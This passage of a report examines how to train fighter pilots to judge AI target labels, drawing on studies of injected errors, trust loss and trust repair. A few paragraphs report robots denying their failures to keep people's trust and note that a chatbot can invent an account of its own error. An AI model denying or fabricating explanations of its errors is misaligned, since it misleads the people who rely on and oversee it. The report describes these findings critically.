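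A quick reaction may show only that a pilot has learned to expect trouble. In one test flight, the mechanism that moves the ailerons jammed. The problem-solving group first responded after a median of 11.9 seconds, compared with 31.4 seconds for the other group, but six of the ten problem-solvers could not explain afterwards what had gone wrong, compared with three of the ten others.

Van Leeuwen suggests several reasons for the weak results. The problem-solving pilots found the preferred solution in only 42% of the training scenarios, which may have been too few for them to learn much. Two of the test failures triggered warnings on the main display, and the groups handled those two failures very similarly. If on-screen warnings hide the benefit of training, AI errors may test it better, because an assistant usually gives no warning that its label is wrong.

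A later version of the experiment had clearer results. Van Leeuwen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Using problem-based exploratory training to improve pilot understanding of autopilot functions*, divided 45 pilots into three groups of 15. One group learned the solutions in advance, another explored without help, and a third explored with two scripted hints for each failure. The first hint, such as a question about whether the pilot could find out the aircraft's current heading, narrowed down the possible causes. The second narrowed down the solutions. The two experiments used the same simulator and test scenarios and may have shared some pilots, so they are not fully independent.

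| Training | Failures correctly diagnosed in the test |
|---|---|
| Solutions given in advance | 48.6% |
| Exploration without hints | 51.4% |
| Exploration with hints | 74.3% |

Pilots who had explored with hints diagnosed significantly more failures than either other group. They did not score higher on a written test of how the autopilot worked, so they seem to have become better at using what they knew. Van Leeuwen and colleagues found no significant difference between diagnoses of new and practised failures, which suggests that the skill carried over to problems the pilots had not seen.

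This is stronger evidence of transfer than anything from the Berlin experiments, but the task made generalising easier. Every failure affected part of one connected system, so a pilot who had learned to ask which sensor supplied which autopilot mode could ask the same question about a new fault. The pilots also had little reason to become complacent, because they knew the researchers were testing them and every test flight contained a failure. The experiment therefore shows that guided practice can teach people to diagnose an unfamiliar problem, but it doesn't show whether they would suspect a problem when the automation seemed to be working.

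The hints may be the most useful part for error injection. Letting a pilot struggle with a wrong label and then revealing the answer is the method that did little better than giving the solution in advance. A hint such as "Which sensors does this label depend on?" would make the pilot more likely to find the conflict on their own. The instructor would need to stop giving such hints before the final test, because pilots will not have them in combat.

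### Matching errors to checking skills

Training designers need a way to sort errors so that a course covers different skills rather than several versions of the same one. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (2024) describes a classification by Skraaning and Jamieson that groups automation errors by their visible symptoms to help design training scenarios. The paper also proposes a second classification to complement it. For pilots, it may be most useful to group errors by the check that would expose them.

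The matches below are inferences from the experiments with students and civilian pilots. No experiment has tested them with fighter pilots.

| Injected error | Checking skill it would probably train | Skill it would probably leave unpractised |
|---|---|---|
| No alert for an approaching fighter | Searching raw displays while the assistant is silent | Questioning a label |
| An airliner labelled hostile | Comparing a label with independent evidence before firing | Searching when there is no label |
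| A missile radar labelled as a decoy | Looking for signs of danger behind a reassuring label | Questioning a label that calls for an attack |
| A high confidence score when the sensors disagree | Reading the individual sensors behind a combined score | Detecting a decoy that fools every sensor |
| A wingman that reports being on course but turns away | Comparing its reports with its position over time | Checking its choice of target |

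A missile radar labelled as a decoy should have its own row because it combines features of the two main kinds of error. It is a wrong recommendation, since the assistant has given a label that the pilot can check. But it feels like a miss, because a pilot who believes the label sees no threat. Practice with false hostile labels might not carry over to it, even though both are mistakes in identification.

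Pilots could use the same drill for all five errors, predicting what an independent source should show if the assistant is right. When the assistant is silent, for example, the pilot would predict an empty patch of sky on the raw radar. Using the drill for every kind of error might give pilots the kind of common principle that seemed to help in Delft. A squadron could test this by leaving one of the five errors out of training and injecting it only in the final assessment. If the trained pilots caught that error more often than an untrained group, without rejecting more correct output, they would have learned something more general than the errors they had practised on.

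## How many errors to inject, and when

After choosing which errors to inject, an instructor has to decide how often to inject them. Suppose a real assistant mislabels one radar track in 1,000, and a simulator session has 20 tracks. At the realistic rate, a pilot would see an error about once in 50 sessions, far too rarely for practice. Two errors in every ten labels would give plenty of practice, but the pilot might conclude that the real assistant is wrong that often and start checking or rejecting good labels.

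### What two errors in ten could teach

Bayes' rule shows how a pilot might revise an estimate of the error rate with experience. Suppose a trainee begins with a uniform prior, which means treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The estimate is then:

- Estimated failure rate = (failures seen + 1) / (uses seen + 2)

After two failures in ten uses, the estimate is 3/12, or 25%. After n further uses, all correct, it is 3/(12 + n).

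If the AI fails with probability p, and a check catches a failure with probability d and so avoids a loss L, the check saves p × d × L on average. It is worthwhile when this exceeds c, the time and effort it takes in the same units as L, which means p must be greater than c/(dL). With c = 1, d = 0.8 and L = 50, the threshold is 2.5%. The trainee's estimate of p falls to this level after 108 further correct uses.

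If the assistant's true error rate is 1%, each check uses 1 unit and saves only 0.4 on average, so a trainee who checks all 108 labels loses about 65 units. The needless checking would probably continue past 108 labels, because the assistant has only a 34% chance of getting that many right in a row, and each new error raises the trainee's estimate of the error rate again. But if the true rate is 5%, each check saves 2 units on average, and the trainee is right to keep checking.

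The threshold also depends heavily on the stakes and how much time the pilot has. In these invented cases, d is always 0.8.

| Situation | c | L | Threshold | Correct uses until the estimate reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 | 50 | 2.5% | 108 |
| A wrong label could lead to shooting down an airliner | 1 | 5,000 | 0.025% | 11,988 |
| An opponent is closing, so a check is costly | 10 | 50 | 25% | 0 |

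The same training could therefore leave a pilot too suspicious of a route suggestion and not suspicious enough of a hostile label.

The calculation uses one failure rate for every label, although an assistant may do well against common radars and badly under jamming. It assumes that the software never changes and that the pilot knows the burden of a check, which can increase within seconds. It also gives old and new experiences equal weight. A trainee who gives recent events more weight might instead lower the estimate by 5% after each correct use, and would then reach the 2.5% threshold after 45 uses.

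The calculation also treats the injected errors as a fair sample of the assistant's work. A trainee who knows that an instructor chose the errors has no reason to infer anything from them about the real error rate, but might anyway.

### Whether frequent errors cause under-reliance

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested practice with an AI that was wrong more often than usual. The 234 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Between two batches of ten reviews, three of the four groups practised on eight reviews for which the AI was right only half the time. They judged its advice, corrected the words it had highlighted as evidence and got immediate feedback. The control group worked through the same number of reviews without this training.

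| Trained participants | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were correct | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they had been wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

After the practice, people used less of the good advice and were no better at resisting the bad. The last figure should have risen if the practice had made them more discerning.

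However, the evidence that the practice caused this is weak. The drop in accuracy was statistically significant, but changes in reliance did not differ significantly between the four groups, including the control group. Fatigue may have caused some of the decline, since the session took about 51 minutes. Participants were also too suspicious at the start, estimating that the AI had been right on 5.8 of the first ten reviews when it had been right on eight. Pilots who start out relying too much on an assistant might respond differently, especially if they have sensor readings to check.

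Errors don't always make people rely on automation less. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 people use an imperfect aid to detect threats while doing a tracking task. As they gained experience, they relied on the aid more and performed better. In the process-control experiment, training with automation that was right only half the time had little effect on later performance.

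Training without errors is also risky. Singh, Tiwari and Singh trained 120 non-pilots on a flight simulation with automation of low, moderate or high reliability. Constant high reliability made them more complacent about malfunctions.

### Early and late errors

In the two experiments in *When Algorithms Err* (2023), a large error soon after people started using an algorithm caused a substantial and lasting drop in their reliance on it. An error after long use had a smaller, temporary effect. Timing had no significant effect when people had more control over how they used the algorithm's predictions. A pilot who has time to check a label has more control than one who can only accept or reject it, so the timing of errors may matter less when pilots can check.

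Trust ratings, by contrast, seem to depend on how recently the system made errors. In *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid* (Sanchez, 2006), people drove a simulated farm vehicle with a system that warned of deer ahead. They could check a warning by holding down a key that revealed the view outside. The system made its errors in the first half of the session, in the second half or throughout. People whose systems had erred more recently trusted them less and thought them less reliable.

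Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 online participants 14 images with AI classifications. At most one classification was wrong, and the error was always a false alarm. Some participants played a military operator looking for security risks, and others moderated social media. When the last image contained a severe error, mean trust was 2.72 out of 5, compared with 3.35 for a minor error in the same place. In the military role, trust was about 0.85 points lower after a severe final error than after no error.

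These findings are compatible with those in *When Algorithms Err*. People who see an error in the last image rate their trust before they can see the AI perform well again, so their ratings are a poor guide to what they will do next week. In a study by Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), 208 people judged legal cases with AI advice, and their trust fell after both early and late errors.

A lasting drop in reliance is useful for training only if pilots mostly rely less on wrong labels. The larger Berlin experiment gives some reason for optimism, since participants checked thoroughly for two hours after an early error. But Scielzo and Lin suggest that early accuracy anchors trust, which is a reason not to make the assistant seem useless from the start.

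It might be sensible to start with correct labels, inject an error once the pilot has begun relying on them, and then return to correct labels. This would also recreate the conditions of a first failure. He et al. compared three orders of practice and found no significant difference, although the group that began with wrong advice later used less of the AI's good advice.

### Practising for rare events

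People often miss rare things even when they are looking for them. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports the same problem in breast cancer screening. Clinicians missed cancers when 1% of the cases they saw had cancer, but found the same cancers when half the cases did.

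Searching an image is different from judging an AI's label, but wrong labels from a good assistant are also rare. A pilot who catches nine of ten errors in a session full of them may do much worse when errors are rare. Scores from such a session should therefore be treated as a best case.

Extra practice targets can help people find rare ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to find a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the ordinary displays. Adding 50 displays with feedback helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. The extra displays worked about equally well in one block or spread through the session.

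In a later experiment, Becker and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 students as they looked for a T or an O. With the extra displays, students found 76% of the targets, compared with 68% without them, but inspected about the same number of items before deciding there was no target. They looked sooner at items resembling the target they had practised on most. If the same happened with pilots, practice could help them look in the right place without spending more time checking. In another experiment, the extra displays did not help students find a target that never appeared in them. Similarly, practice with missed alarms did not visibly help the Berlin students with false diagnoses.

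Becker and colleagues also tested whether the feedback was necessary. They concluded that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, rather than from feedback alone. Instructors who inject errors want to avoid making pilots think real errors are more common than they are, but that false impression may be part of what makes practice work. Telling pilots how rare real errors are could remove some of the benefit.

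Despite this false impression, the students raised few false alarms, but a T is easy to recognise once someone looks at it. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, an earlier experiment in which people searched for knives and guns found that bursts of frequent targets improved detection but also produced more false alarms. The same may happen when pilots judge ambiguous radar tracks.

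Airports already use a form of this practice. Becker and colleagues describe Threat Image Projection, which adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners who spot it learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly scores fall below a set standard have to retrain. An air force could scatter false labels through simulator missions flown for other purposes, since it could not safely plant them on combat flights.

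Inserting test cases may not add much where a second person already checks. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. A pilot in a single-seat fighter could ask a wingman for a second opinion, but only if there is time and the wingman has different evidence.

### Announced and surprise errors

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes planting mistakes in AI advice to see whether people catch them. It compares these drills to the fake scam emails that companies send their own staff. In its medical example, the AI adds a small but important mistake to about one in 1,000 of the emails it drafts for doctors, and the system blocks any of these flawed emails that a doctor tries to send.

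Surprise makes a drill more realistic but also more dangerous. For military operators who watch for threats, Hunter and colleagues recommend long sessions of sustained vigilance in a dedicated training environment. They have not tested the drills, but they suggest a trial with at least 150 medical students, some of whom would encounter one or two planted errors and get feedback before continuing.

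Pilots who know that a simulator session is about AI errors will probably check more than usual, so the instructor learns whether they can catch an error but not whether they normally would. Announced errors are therefore better for teaching, and surprise errors for assessment. In the Delft experiments, pilots who had practised with unpredictable failures coped better with a new combination of them, which is a reason to include some surprise in teaching too.

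Instructors could tell pilots at the start of the course that any session may contain errors, without saying which ones do. The number of errors should vary between sessions and sometimes be zero, because if every session had exactly two, a pilot who had found both could safely stop looking. Hunter and colleagues warn that people may become anxious if they think someone could trick them at any moment, so instructors should explain why they inject errors and watch for damage to morale.

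### When to repeat the training

There is little evidence on how often pilots would need a refresher. Becker and colleagues compared practice in one block with practice spread through a single session, so they did not test gaps of weeks or months. The researchers who tested people a week after process-control training did not try refreshers either.

Occasional surprise errors, like those used at airports, would be a better guide to when a pilot needs a refresher than a fixed date. They could reveal that the pilot has stopped checking in conditions where the assistant is weak, or can no longer interpret the evidence. In the Bayesian example, a pilot who sees 40 labels a week would get through the 108 correct uses in less than three weeks. If the assistant is very reliable, the pilot should be checking less by then, and another session full of errors would just restart the needless checks.

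### Ways to limit needless suspicion

The simplest remedy is to tell pilots the assistant's real error rate. Suppose a pilot starts with the uniform prior and accepts a test record of ten errors in 1,000 labels. The pilot's estimate of the error rate is then 1.1%, and counting two injected errors in ten labels as real raises it only to 1.3%. The experiment that Lee and See cite offers some support for this remedy, because pilots who knew that a traffic display was only partly reliable divided their attention better.

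Pilots need to know which kind of error the assistant tends to make, as well as how often it makes errors. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* used a mine-detection aid with two settings, each of which was right on 83 of 100 trials. One setting produced 6 false alarms and 11 misses, and the other produced 12 false alarms and 5 misses. Only some participants were told about the aid's bias.

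Tying errors to recognisable conditions could help trainees distrust the AI more selectively. Suppose five of the trainee's ten uses are under jamming and include both errors, while the other five are in clear conditions and have none. A trainee who keeps a separate estimate for each condition would put the failure rate at 43% under jamming and 14% in clear conditions. The estimate for clear conditions would fall to 2.5% after 33 more correct uses there, compared with 108 for a single estimate covering both conditions.

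Real assistants are also likely to fail more often on harder problems. *Transparent systems, opaque results* made a ship-navigation aid err more often on such problems for that reason. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists an experiment that gave people descriptions of an AI's failure patterns and measured how well they detected errors and whether they relied on it appropriately. In combat, however, an opponent may fool the assistant in clear conditions, so a few injected errors should occur where pilots do not expect them.

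An instructor can also mix in more correct labels. After two errors in 100 labels, the trainee's estimate of the error rate is 2.9%, and only 18 more correct labels bring it down to 2.5%. This takes more simulator time, though pilots could do some of this training on a desktop trainer. It also makes the errors rarer and so harder to catch, which is a more realistic test.

Scoring how often pilots reject correct AI output matters whichever of these methods an instructor uses. Hunter and colleagues propose drills that people pass by rejecting the planted mistakes, so someone who rejected everything would also pass. They recognise that under-reliance matters too, and call for more work on measuring both over-reliance and under-reliance.

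| Remedy | What researchers have tested | What they would still need to test for pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the real error rate | Informing users about an aid's reliability or bias | Whether disclosure offsets frequent injected errors |
| Tie errors to conditions | Describing an AI's failure patterns to users | Whether pilots still catch errors in other conditions |
| Mix in many correct labels | Practice with automation of different reliabilities | The best ratio when the number of errors stays the same |
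| Score needless rejection | Measuring both kinds of mistake, as He and colleagues did | Whether such scores improve pilots' later decisions |

### When the software changes

A software update can make this training outdated. If engineers retrain a model between flights, as Lockheed Martin's engineers did, a pilot who has practised on an error might keep rejecting labels that are now correct. The new version may also make errors that nobody has practised on.

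After the AI is updated, a pilot's experience with the old version should count for less. Suppose the pilot's estimate of the AI's error rate has fallen to 3/120, or 2.5%. One more error would normally raise it to 4/121, or 3.3%. If the pilot gives the old evidence a tenth of its former weight, the estimate stays at 2.5% until an error occurs, but a single error then raises it to 10%. The pilot should be readier to revise the estimate after an update, but doesn't need to assume that the new version is worse.

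Pilots can't be relied on to notice when an assistant gets worse. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, analysed an experiment in which 60 people used an aid whose reliability sometimes fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. They estimated how large a drop would give people a 50% chance of reporting a failure. Over 80 to 100 trials, the drop had to be larger when the aid started at 90% reliability than when it started at 75%.

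With a more accurate assistant, one pilot may see too few errors to tell whether the error rate has changed. Suppose an update raises the rate from 1% to 2%. In 100 labels, the chance of seeing at least two errors rises from 26% to 60%, so seeing two or more is only weak evidence of a change. A squadron that pools its pilots' reports would detect the change much sooner.

An update can also break the source that pilots have learned to check. Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, had 192 people monitor simulated air traffic. Some had automation that resolved conflicts between aircraft, and others also had a display that highlighted the conflicts. When only the automatic resolution failed, people with a working display noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people without one and were 8 percentage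 points less likely to miss it. When the display failed as well, people who had been using it were 15 points more likely to miss the resolution failure than people who had never had it. If an update changes both an assistant's labels and the processed sensor page behind them, both may be wrong in the same way, and a pilot who compares them would find that they agree.

Before each release, engineers could run the training scenarios through the new version. Instructors could then drop errors that the new version no longer makes, or use those scenarios to show pilots which labels they can now accept. They could also inject new errors based on failures that engineers find in testing, ideally before pilots meet those failures in flight.

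## How trust falls and recovers after an error

Trust in an AI usually falls sharply after an error and recovers slowly while the AI performs well. A pilot who attacks a decoy on the AI's advice will probably trust its next target label less, even if engineers fix the fault overnight, which the US Air Force hopes to make possible. Whether to speed up the recovery depends on whether the AI is reliable enough to justify that trust. If the fault remains, a pilot whose trust recovers quickly could make the same mistake again.

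### Why one error outweighs many successes

In early experiments by Lee and Moray (1992), people's trust in automation rose steadily as they used it, fell when a fault occurred and then recovered. Trust did not recover immediately in the first experiment of *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. Both brief and continuing faults affected their trust over several trials. Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), which used a similar plant and a driving simulator, confirmed that a period without errors can restore trust.

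Trust also recovered slowly among the Berlin students who saw an early false diagnosis. Reichenbach and colleagues concluded that failures affect both trust and checking more strongly than correct advice does.

It can be sensible for a pilot's trust to fall quickly after an error and recover slowly. Suppose a pilot is unsure whether an assistant gets 1% or 10% of its labels wrong. An error is ten times as likely from the worse assistant, so seeing one makes the odds that the pilot has the worse assistant ten times higher. A correct label is only 1.1 times as likely from the better assistant (99% against 90%), so it takes about 24 correct labels to offset one error.

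### What makes the fall larger or smaller

Some errors damage trust more than others, and the damage does not always match what the error reveals about the AI. Jieun Lee found that in process-control tasks, whether and how the automation failed could have a fairly small effect on trust, and concluded that people pay more attention to whether a failure involves a critical risk. The same fault in a target-identification model might waste a missile on one mission and kill an ally on another. Killing an ally is a good reason to check the model's labels more carefully when lives depend on them, but it does not show that the model makes errors more often.

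People also lose more trust in an aid when it fails at a task that looks easy to them. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) had people look for targets with an automated aid that made mistakes either only on difficult trials or on both difficult and easy ones. People who had seen it fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, and they performed worse overall.

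The tasks that are hard for software can differ from those that are hard for people, so an aid that fails at something pilots find easy may still do well at something they find hard. An assistant might confuse two common radars that any pilot could tell apart, yet identify rare signals better than the pilot can. A pilot who sees it confuse the common radars may assume it is even worse at harder tasks, as is often true of people, and reject its advice where it is most useful. Madhavan and colleagues recommended telling people specifically what an aid does badly.

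An error may also reduce trust less if people understand its cause. *Maintaining Human-AI Trust* (Kox, 2025) cites an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people trusted and relied on an aid more when they knew why it might make mistakes. It also cites later work in which people inferred the reasons themselves by watching the aid. Knowing the cause should help a pilot tell which labels to doubt, but it doesn't make those labels more accurate.

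A repeated error gives people more evidence that something is wrong, but it also becomes easier to predict. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve six shape puzzles with a robot that failed during the second, fourth and sixth. The robot froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to grip a piece and carried on as if it were holding one. Eighteen people saw the same failure three times, and the other 36 saw each type of failure once.

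Mean trust in the robot fell from 6.66 to 5.69 out of 7 after the first failure. Later trust ratings did not differ significantly between people who saw repeated failures and those who saw varied ones. People who saw varied failures rated the robot as less intelligent after the second failure, but this difference disappeared by the third. The study measured only ratings, and the group that saw repeated failures was small.

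People may tolerate a predictable weakness more easily because they can work around it. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI planning system more, even though the system remained imperfect, because they learned to anticipate and adjust its suggestions. A pilot who knows that the assistant confuses a particular decoy with a missile radar could likewise trust the assistant more overall while trusting its "missile radar" label less.

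### Recovery through correct performance

The simplest way for an AI to regain trust is to perform well. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) tracked this recovery during a firefighting game that lasted about 20 minutes. Halfway through, a robot teammate declined to help the player immediately because it was evacuating someone the player couldn't see. The robot told 19 players only "I'm busy" and gave another 19 an explanation. In both cases it came to help after 30 seconds and cooperated for the rest of the game.

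| Mean trust, out of 10 | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Players who received no explanation regained about half of the trust they had lost. Players who received one regained nearly all of it, although their trust had at first fallen almost as far. An instructor who asked for a trust rating right after explaining an error might therefore conclude too early that the explanation hadn't helped. Webb and colleagues measured only trust ratings, and the game forced players to use the robot for some fires.

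In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) also looked at what people did. In each of 60 trials, participants chose whether to let a robot deliver medicine on its own or steer it themselves. The robot succeeded 75% of the time on its own. The researchers used the choices of 16 participants to fit a model in which a person's trust is always either high or low. People let the robot work alone in 91% to 100% of trials when their trust was high, depending on the difficulty of the delivery, and in about half when it was low.

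According to the model, a person with low trust had a 21% chance of returning to high trust after a successful delivery, and a 69% chance of doing so within five successes in a row. But people with low trust often steered the robot themselves, and they had no chance of recovering trust on those trials. If they let the robot work alone half the time and it succeeds on 75% of those trials, their chance of recovering on any given trial is only about 8% (0.5 × 0.75 × 0.21). Recovery would then take about 13 trials on average, compared with about five if every trial were a successful solo delivery.

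A pilot could get stuck in the same way by rejecting the assistant's labels and never finding out that most of them were right. In a simulator, the instructor can prevent this by revealing which labels were correct, including the ones the pilot rejected.

### Messages from the AI

De Visser, Pak and Shaw (2018) proposed designing autonomous systems that repair trust, much as people do after letting a colleague down. A later version of their framework added trust dampening, or lowering expectations that are too high. Pak and Rovira (2023), in *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies*, define trust repair as something a system does to raise a person's trust after damaging it. By that definition, a repair can succeed even if the system is no more reliable than before.

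Pak and Rovira treat such messages as attempts at persuasion. An explanation gives people information to think about, so its effect should last and grow with repetition, but only if they have the time and motivation to consider it. An apology without an explanation appeals to emotion. It should work even when people are busy, but wear off sooner and weaken with repetition. These predictions come mostly from research on persuasion. If they hold for pilots, explanations belong in the debrief, because a pilot in combat is unlikely to have attention to spare.

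Kox tested apologies and explanations with 66 participants, most of them students, in a military game. A robot advised them to move forward because it detected no enemies, and they then met one. Every participant heard the robot admit its mistake. Some also heard it apologize, some heard it explain that the enemy had been carrying an ally's weapon, and some heard both.

Trust ratings rose significantly only in the group that heard both the apology and the explanation, though the increase after the apology alone was close to significant (p = 0.056). But the group that heard both had lost the most trust before hearing the message, so some of its larger gain may have been a return to normal. It still finished with less trust than the group that heard neither.

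The messages had no significant effect on how willing people said they were to follow the robot's next advice, which was to take shelter from an enemy. Average willingness to take shelter fell from 5.85 out of 7 before the error to 4.43 afterwards. This is odd, because a missed enemy is a reason to doubt the robot when it reports that the way is clear, but not much of a reason to ignore its warnings. An apology doesn't correct that misunderstanding, but an instructor could by explaining which kind of output had failed.

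In the experiment closest to a military test, Kox showed 64 civilians and 65 military personnel videos of a house search in which a drone wrongly reported that an area was safe. Some participants then heard an apology that gave a faulty camera signal as the cause. Among civilians, trust rose by 0.80 points on a six-point scale with the apology and by 0.34 without it. Among military personnel, the apology made no significant difference. Kox analysed the two groups separately, so these results don't prove that they respond differently. None of the military participants were identified as fighter pilots, and participants watching the videos made no real decision about whether to rely on the drone.

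Every participant watched two house searches, and in one the drone gave a certainty figure with its advice, such as "70% certainty". Both groups trusted the drone more when it gave a figure, and civilians' trust also fell less after the error. An accurate figure is more useful to a pilot than an apology because the pilot sees it before deciding.

Tabatabaei and colleagues found that even a vague admission of error can help. After some failures, the robot apologised and said that something might have gone wrong. After others, it named the problem and, where necessary, corrected it. When the robot had misplaced or dropped a piece, both responses led to considerably higher trust ratings than silence did. The difference between the two was not significant, though the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage for the fuller response.

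In Mangalindan's experiment, a robot displayed one of four kinds of message after a failed delivery. A model then estimated how each kind affected trust, which was inferred from participants' later choices.

| Message after a failure | Chance that high trust stayed high | Chance that low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 88% | 0% |
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation | 74% | 10% |
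| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

Of the messages, denial was best at preserving high trust, and a long explanation was best at restoring lost trust. But the long explanation was only about half as likely to restore trust as one successful delivery. These estimates come from 16 people, so small differences between the messages may be due to chance.

A promise to do better after an error is risky because it can be broken. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite one study in which such a promise raised trust more than an explanation did, and another in which a further failure damaged trust more when the robot had made a promise than when it had not responded to its earlier failure. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which reviews research on how robots can recover from failures, reports that apologies, explanations and promises all become less effective as failures accumulate.

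The University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023) describes an experiment in which Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert had 240 people work with a robot that made three mistakes. After each mistake, the robot apologised, denied responsibility, explained itself or promised to improve. None of these responses had fully restored people's ratings of its trustworthiness by the third mistake. An assistant that keeps making mistakes should lose trust, and a message that prevented this would be dangerous.

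The results also vary with the person and the kind of error. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, suggest that an apology may work better on people who think a robot can feel emotion. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that people generally preferred chatbot apologies that included an explanation, but disagreed about what was appropriate when the chatbot had made something up. A chatbot can also make up the explanation, so a pilot shouldn't assume that an AI's account of its own error is accurate.

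### When restored trust is undeserved

In Mangalindan's experiment, successfully repairing trust could leave people worse off. Participants earned 50 points when the robot delivered the medicine on its own, lost 100 when it failed, and earned 30 for steering it themselves. With a 75% success rate, letting the robot work alone earned an average of 12.5 points (0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100). The robot would have needed a success rate of about 87% to match the 30 points for steering.

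People with low trust were therefore making the better choice whenever they took control. A denial that kept someone's trust high encouraged a choice that lost 17.5 points per delivery on average. The scoring ignored the extra effort of steering, so some participants may have given up points for convenience. A pilot who keeps accepting an assistant's labels because checking is tiring could be making the same trade with much higher stakes. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against using denial to deceive people, but a sincere apology would cause the same problem if it restored trust in an equally unreliable robot.

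In the firefighting game, by contrast, the robot had refused for a good reason and went on to cooperate. The explanation was true, so the players who regained their trust had not been misled. An explanation might also be the right way to restore a pilot's trust in an uncrewed wingman that leaves its assigned position to avoid a missile, because the pilot lost trust without knowing why the aircraft moved.

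Kox similarly says that a fall in trust can be a useful response to poor performance, and that repair is most relevant when people have lost trust in a reliable AI. So before trying to restore a pilot's trust, an instructor needs to know how reliable the AI now is for that kind of label, and whether the pilot is rejecting labels that are good enough to use.

### Corrections and debriefs by people

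After an error, an engineer can fix the fault and an instructor can show the pilot which labels are still likely to be wrong, neither of which an apology can do. Either may restore trust, but the best outcome of a debrief may be that the pilot trusts some labels more and others less.

There is little direct evidence on this route. The closest is from Mangalindan's experiment, where one of the long explanations for a failure was that the camera was smudged and a staff member had cleaned the lens. Together, the long explanations had a 10% chance of restoring low trust, and the researchers suggest that hearing about a remedy helped. But no one had cleaned the lens, and the robots kept failing a quarter of the time. The experiment shows that a claim of human repair can persuade people even when it is false, which is a reason to verify such claims before passing them on to pilots.

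Pilots can't easily tell from their own experience whether an assistant's flaw has been fixed. Suppose an assistant used to mislabel 10% of a certain type of decoy, and engineers say they have fixed it. If the fix did nothing, the assistant would still have a 12% chance of labeling the next 20 decoys correctly. Engineers can run far more tests, and if the new version correctly labels 299 different simulated decoys in a row, they can be 95% confident that its error rate on decoys like those is below 1%. Replaying only the decoy it mislabeled would prove much less, because the engineers may have trained the new version on that very case. They also need to test it on real missile radars, since a model that labels everything a decoy would pass the decoy test.

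### An illustrative debrief

The following invented debrief shows how an instructor might restore only as much trust in an assistant as it deserves. It is not a tested protocol, and its numbers are hypothetical.

In a simulated mission, the assistant labels a signal "missile radar", and 20 seconds later the pilot fires at its source. The source is a decoy that copies the radar's signal. The instructor asks what the pilot saw, then replays the recording. Eight seconds after the label appeared, an infrared image from an uncrewed wingman became available. It showed a cold object, whereas a working radar and its generator would usually be warm.

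The instructor then works out how much that evidence was worth. In this exercise, 25% of the assistant's "missile radar" labels are really decoys. The infrared image looks cold for 90% of decoys but also for 20% of real radars, perhaps because the crew has hidden the generator. Once the pilot sees a cold object, the chance that it is a decoy rises from 25% to 60%:

- 0.25 × 0.9 / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 0.60

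That was a good reason to look again before firing, if there was time. But there was still a 40% chance that the radar was real. If a friendly aircraft had already been within range of its missiles, firing immediately might have been the right decision, and the instructor should say so.

Engineers have rerun the scenario, changing one input at a time, to find out why the assistant failed. The label changes when they alter the timing of the radio pulses but stays the same whatever the infrared image shows, so the instructor can tell the pilot that the assistant bases its label on the radio signal, not the infrared image. This explanation comes from a test, so it doesn't depend on the assistant describing its own reasoning correctly.

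The same error is likely to recur wherever an enemy uses transmitters that copy real radars. Cloud would hide the infrared evidence and make the error harder to catch, so the pilot would need another source, such as a second wingman's radar image. The instructor also uses results from tests in similar conditions to show where the assistant remains dependable.

| The assistant's label | Labels tested | Correct | Guidance for the pilot |
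|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian air-traffic radar | 500 | 497 (99.4%) | Accept unless other evidence conflicts |
| Military surveillance radar | 500 | 495 (99%) | Accept unless other evidence conflicts |
| Missile radar, in an area with decoys | 200 | 150 (75%) | Compare with infrared or another source before firing, if time allows |

The pilot then flies a new scenario with all three kinds of label, including some real missile radars. Afterwards, the instructor asks the pilot to rate their trust in each kind and compares the ratings with what the pilot did. If the pilot checked the missile-radar labels and accepted most of the others promptly, the debrief had the intended effect. If the pilot checked everything, the instructor should go back over the labels that were right. If the pilot reported renewed trust but fired at another decoy without looking at the available infrared image, the higher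 rating is a warning sign.

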